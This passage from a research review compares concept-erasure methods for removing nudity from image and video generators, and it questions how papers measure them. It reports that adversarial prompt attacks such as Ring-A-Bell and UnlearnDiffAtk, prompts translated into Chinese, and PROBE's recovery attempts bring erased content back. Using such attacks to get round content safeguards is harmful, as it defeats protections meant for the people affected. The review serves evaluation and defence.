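BAGEL was safer overall when generating images than when answering these questions, the reverse of its pattern in UniSAFE, so we can't tell from either benchmark which ability is riskier. A model can also score well on image safety because it lacks the skill to produce the harmful image. Peng and colleagues note that BAGEL's privacy score may be high because it cannot draw recognisable people.

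In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty when they compared five unified models with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They generated ten images for each of 1,184 unsafe prompts, with external filters switched off. On one set of long prompts, 28.0% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, as were 20.0% of those from its Turbo version. For the unified models, the share ranged from 30.0% for TokenFlow to 61.3% for Janus-Pro.

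Much of Stable Diffusion's apparent safety may come from failed images. On 50 prompts with complex language, 80% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were damaged or only displayed text, compared with at most 4.5% for any unified model. The safety classifier labeled 99.4% of the damaged images safe. Stable Diffusion's images were damaged almost as often when the same prompts were made harmless, so the unsafe words weren't the main cause. When Leng and colleagues translated the long prompts into Chinese, neither version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced any unsafe images, while 24.3% of the images from the unified model VILA-U were unsafe.

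Users may therefore be able to request a concept from a unified model in many more ways. An erasure edit that works for a concept's English name could fail for a Chinese prompt or an indirect description, although Leng and colleagues didn't test edited models.

### What a proper test would measure

A proper test would start by stating the goal of the erasure, because the same result can count as success or failure. If a model can no longer recognise nudity, the erasure has failed a developer who wanted the model to keep moderating photos. But a developer who erases a private person's face may want the model to stop recognising it.

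The same model would then take the following tests before and after erasure:

1. Draw the concept from its name, from descriptions and from prompts in other languages.
2. Recognise the concept in new photos that weren't part of training, with scores compared with random guessing.
3. Answer written questions about the concept without a picture.
4. Describe the concept without naming it, then draw from that description.
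5. Repeat these tasks for closely related concepts that should remain.

The fourth test would be more informative if the edited model also received a description from the unedited model. If it can draw a parachute from that description but not from its own, the edit has weakened its ability to describe a parachute but not its ability to draw one. If it can draw one from either description, the edit has mainly blocked the name.

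Researchers could also erase only a model's ability to recognize a concept and check whether its ability to draw that concept suffers, then do the reverse. Comparing Liquid with Janus-Pro in this way would help show whether separate image encoders make it easier to remove one ability and keep the other. Each method would need its own tuning, because changing a shared learning rate reversed the ranking of two methods in Chew and colleagues' tests.

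Tests of image generation should separately count refusals, damaged images and intact images without the concept, because a nudity detector could find no nudity in any of them. Tests of moderation should include both harmful and harmless images, some of them generated by the model itself. If every test image were harmful, a model that flags everything would appear to have kept its ability to recognise nudity.

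## How far can the reported results be compared and trusted?

Nudity rates from different papers can't be ranked against each other, because each group chooses its own prompts, detector settings and versions of the older methods. ESD removed 78% of nudity from Flux Dev in one paper and 13% in another. Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable. Some adversarial prompts can still bring back erased content, even after the strongest edits.

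### What a nudity figure counts

NudeNet gives each exposed body part it detects a confidence score between 0 and 1, and researchers choose the threshold for counting a detection. Jiang and colleagues use 0.6 in their tests of Z-Erase, while Ziv and Sharif use the detector's default of 0.2. If the highest scores in three images were 0.7, 0.4 and 0.25, the 0.6 threshold would count one image and the 0.2 threshold would count all three.

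The papers also use different units. Jiang and colleagues count detected body parts across all 4,703 I2P prompts, so the 649 detections for unedited Z-Image Turbo can come from fewer than 649 images. Ziv and Sharif count images with at least one detection. If an edit covers two of the three exposed parts in a picture, Jiang and colleagues' count for that picture falls from three to one, while Ziv and Sharif still count the picture once.

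Studies also differ in which body parts they count. Ziv and Sharif count only buttocks, the anus, female breasts and genitals. Xie and colleagues, who developed the PROBE test for video models, also list male breasts, armpits, bellies and feet in their breakdown. Armpits, bellies and feet make up 2,381 of the 4,335 detections for unedited CogVideoX-2B. In the same breakdown, T2VUnlearning cut detections of female breasts from 1,003 to 377, but detections of male genitalia rose from 13 to 56. Some of that rise may be spurious, since Gandikota and colleagues found many false alarms in this category.

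The choice of prompts can reverse a ranking. On 1,000 explicit prompts, EraseAnything left less nudity in Flux Schnell (16.1%) than ESD, UCE or SPEED, a refinement of UCE. On the milder I2P prompts, it left the most (4.0%, compared with 2.7% for ESD). The unedited model produced only 4.3% on those prompts. Ziv and Sharif nevertheless write that the order of the methods stays the same.

The measured size of an effect can change with the detector, even on the same images. ESD removed 78% of nudity from Flux Dev in Ziv and Sharif's tests when measured with NudeNet, but 47% when measured with SD-Checker, the safety filter that came with early versions of Stable Diffusion.

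Human judges could show which detector is more accurate, but Ziv and Sharif did not use any because the judges would have had to view explicit images. Jiang and colleagues, who call detectors "often unreliable", asked 30 people to rate images from several methods. Z-Erase did best overall, but the participants rated erasure of objects, artistic styles and abstract concepts, not nudity.

### ESD and EraseAnything in three papers

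The table follows two methods through three papers. Percentages in brackets show how much of the original nudity each method removed.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Ziv and Sharif | Grebe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Z-Image Turbo | Flux Dev | Flux Dev |
| Prompts | 4,703 from I2P | 1,000 explicit prompts | 931 sexual prompts from I2P |
| NudeNet threshold | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unit | Body parts | Images | Images |
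| Version of ESD | ESD-u, acting on text tokens only | Guidance and learning rate chosen by grid search | Queries and keys in dual-stream blocks, 500 updates |
| Result for ESD | 649 to 362 (44%) | 25.6% to 5.7% (78%) | 20.2% to 17.6% (13%) |
| Version of EraseAnything | Retrained, acting on text tokens only | Guidance and learning rate chosen by grid search | Publicly released model |
| Result for EraseAnything | 649 to 294 (55%) | 25.6% to 8.2% (68%) | 20.2% to 17.7% (12%) |

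EraseAnything beats ESD in the first paper, loses to it in the second and ties with it in the third, although the second and third papers use the same generator.

Differences in prompts probably explain part of the gap between those two. Grebe and colleagues ran the same ESD model on several sets of prompts, and the share of nudity it removed ranged from 3% on Ring-A-Bell's prompts to 49% on MMA's.

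The rest may come from how each group adapted the methods. Ziv and Sharif searched for the settings that erased the most while preserving ordinary images. Grebe and colleagues used fewer ESD updates for cartoon characters and celebrities than for nudity, but kept the learning rate fixed on Flux. They also changed Concept Ablation to take its target from a frozen copy of the original model instead of the model being edited. These choices matter because a poorly tuned baseline makes a new method look better by comparison.

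Small differences between methods may be due to chance. Grebe and colleagues repeated EraseFlow's training and found that its rate on Ring-A-Bell's prompts varied by about 3.7 points between runs. EraseFlow's lead over EraseAnything on those prompts is 6 points, less than twice that spread. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Ziv and Sharif report how much their nudity results vary between runs.

### Is the concept gone or only harder to reach?

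A model that rarely generates the erased concept from ordinary prompts may have lost the concept, or those prompts may just no longer produce it. Adversarial prompts help distinguish these cases.

On the 285 prompts that Jiang and colleagues used to test column-zeroing, Z-Erase left nudity in 10.5% of images without an attack and in 24.9% under the Ring-A-Bell attack. Its lead over EraseAnything shrank from 11 prompts to 5 under attack. DiT-Localization's rate rose only from 57.9% to 58.9%, but this doesn't prove it is robust, because it already left nudity in most images without an attack.

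On Ring-A-Bell's prompts, GEM removed 55% of the nudity and Z-Erase 73%. Their final rates are close (GEM's is 28.8%), but GEM started from unedited Flux Dev's 63.9% and Z-Erase from unedited Z-Image Turbo's 92.6%. Grebe and colleagues also note that they haven't tested deliberate attempts to get around GEM; their adversarial prompts come from attacks on Stable Diffusion.

Ziv and Sharif tested DICE against Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts don't depend on the edited model, and UnlearnDiffAtk, which adapts its prompts to that model. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced nudity.

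| Attack and model | Unedited | EraseAnything | ESD | UCE | SPEED | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, Flux Schnell | 84.7 | 80.1 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 67.8 | 31.9 |
| Ring-A-Bell, Flux SCFM | 83.8 | 52.6 | 41.5 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 22.4 |
| Ring-A-Bell, SD3.5 Turbo | 72.6 | 72.9 | 19.5 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 12.3 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, Flux Schnell | 87.9 | 84.8 | 75.8 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 45.5 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, Flux SCFM | 90.9 | 72.7 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 88.6 | 50.0 |
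| UnlearnDiffAtk, SD3.5 Turbo | 94.1 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 26.5 |

Flux models can be made to show an erased concept again, and with most of the older methods this happens on more than half of the prompts.

DICE does best in every row, but on Flux SCFM it is only 4.5 points ahead of ESD under the adaptive attack. The percentages in that row are consistent with a set of just 44 prompts, which would make the lead two prompts. DICE also removed most nudity on ordinary explicit prompts, but that is little evidence of how well it holds up against a determined user. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference describe DICE as "raising the bar for adversaries, not as a robust defense".

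### What PROBE recovers from video models

PROBE measures what a video model can still produce after concept erasure. Xie and colleagues compare the rate for each concept in the original model, the erased model, and the erased model after an attempt to recover the concept without changing any weights. They attribute any recovery to information the model had kept.

They applied this test to two sizes of CogVideoX and to Wan2.2. Each cell for an erasure method shows the nudity rate (%) before and after the recovery attempt.

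| Model | Unedited | Negative prompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 42.8, then 56.2 | 35.2, then 56.2 | 19.6, then 28.9 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1 | 47.1, then 61.8 | 38.5, then 58.3 | 11.1, then 12.4 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.3 | 56.1, then 65.3 | 45.8, then 51.7 | 18.6, then 31.3 |

The results for negative prompts and SAFREE are unsurprising, because neither method changes the weights. With T2VUnlearning, about a quarter of the nudity that had been removed came back on CogVideoX-2B and Wan2.2, but only 3% came back on CogVideoX-5B.

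Erased objects returned less often. On CogVideoX-2B, a classifier recognised the ten target objects in 56.2% of cases in the unedited model, 7.4% after T2VUnlearning and 10.3% after the recovery attempt. Recognition of chain saws and garbage trucks stayed at zero.

Xie and colleagues conclude that methods are more robust the deeper they intervene in the model. The results fit that pattern, but the comparison includes only one method at each depth, so T2VUnlearning may have done best for other reasons.

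Human ratings only partly support the reported results. On Wan2.2, the average rating for nudity after SAFREE rose from 0.70 to 1.27 with the recovery attempt, slightly above the original model's 1.25. But for objects erased with T2VUnlearning, the rating fell from 0.70 to 0.52 while the classifier's score rose. Ratings for celebrities also fell on both sizes of CogVideoX. The scale is also unclear, because Xie and colleagues describe yes-or-no judgements but report averages above 1.

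A failed recovery doesn't prove that a concept is gone, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. They tested T2VUnlearning on CogVideoX-2B with P4D, an older method of searching for adversarial prompts. The nudity rate rose only from 19.6% to 20.5%, so P4D alone would have made the erasure look nearly complete. PROBE can also miss content that is recoverable. On HunyuanVideo, its standard version raised the nudity rate from 16.7% to 20.5%, while a simpler version raised it to 27.8%.

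### Which comparisons across architectures hold up

Comparisons are most reliable when one group runs the same method on two models with the same prompts and detector. Ziv and Sharif did this and found that erasure works less well on few-step models. ESD and EraseAnything both removed a smaller share of nudity from each few-step student than from its teacher, whether measured with NudeNet or SD-Checker. For ESD on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the reduction measured with SD-Checker was 28% for the teacher and 14% for the student. However, this evidence comes from one paper and one set of explicit prompts.

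The collapse that Jiang and colleagues saw in Z-Image under ordinary fine-tuning doesn't depend on any detector, because the images turn to noise.

The difference between erasing names and erasing broader concepts on Flux is also too large to be plausibly explained by detector error. With ESD, Grebe and colleagues removed Albert Einstein almost completely but barely reduced nudity on the I2P prompts, using a different detector for each concept.

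PROBE's results don't support a similar conclusion about video architectures. T2VUnlearning's robustness differed greatly between the two sizes of CogVideoX, even though they share a design, and was about the same on CogVideoX-2B and Wan2.2, which have different designs.

Comparisons between U-Nets and transformers are the least reliable. ESD removed 83% of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in its developers' tests. On Flux Dev, Grebe and colleagues found that it removed 13%, but Ziv and Sharif found 78%. Braun and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by running ESD and UCE on both architectures with the same prompts. But UCE edits different layers in the two models, so its weaker result on Flux may be due more to how it was adapted than to the architecture.
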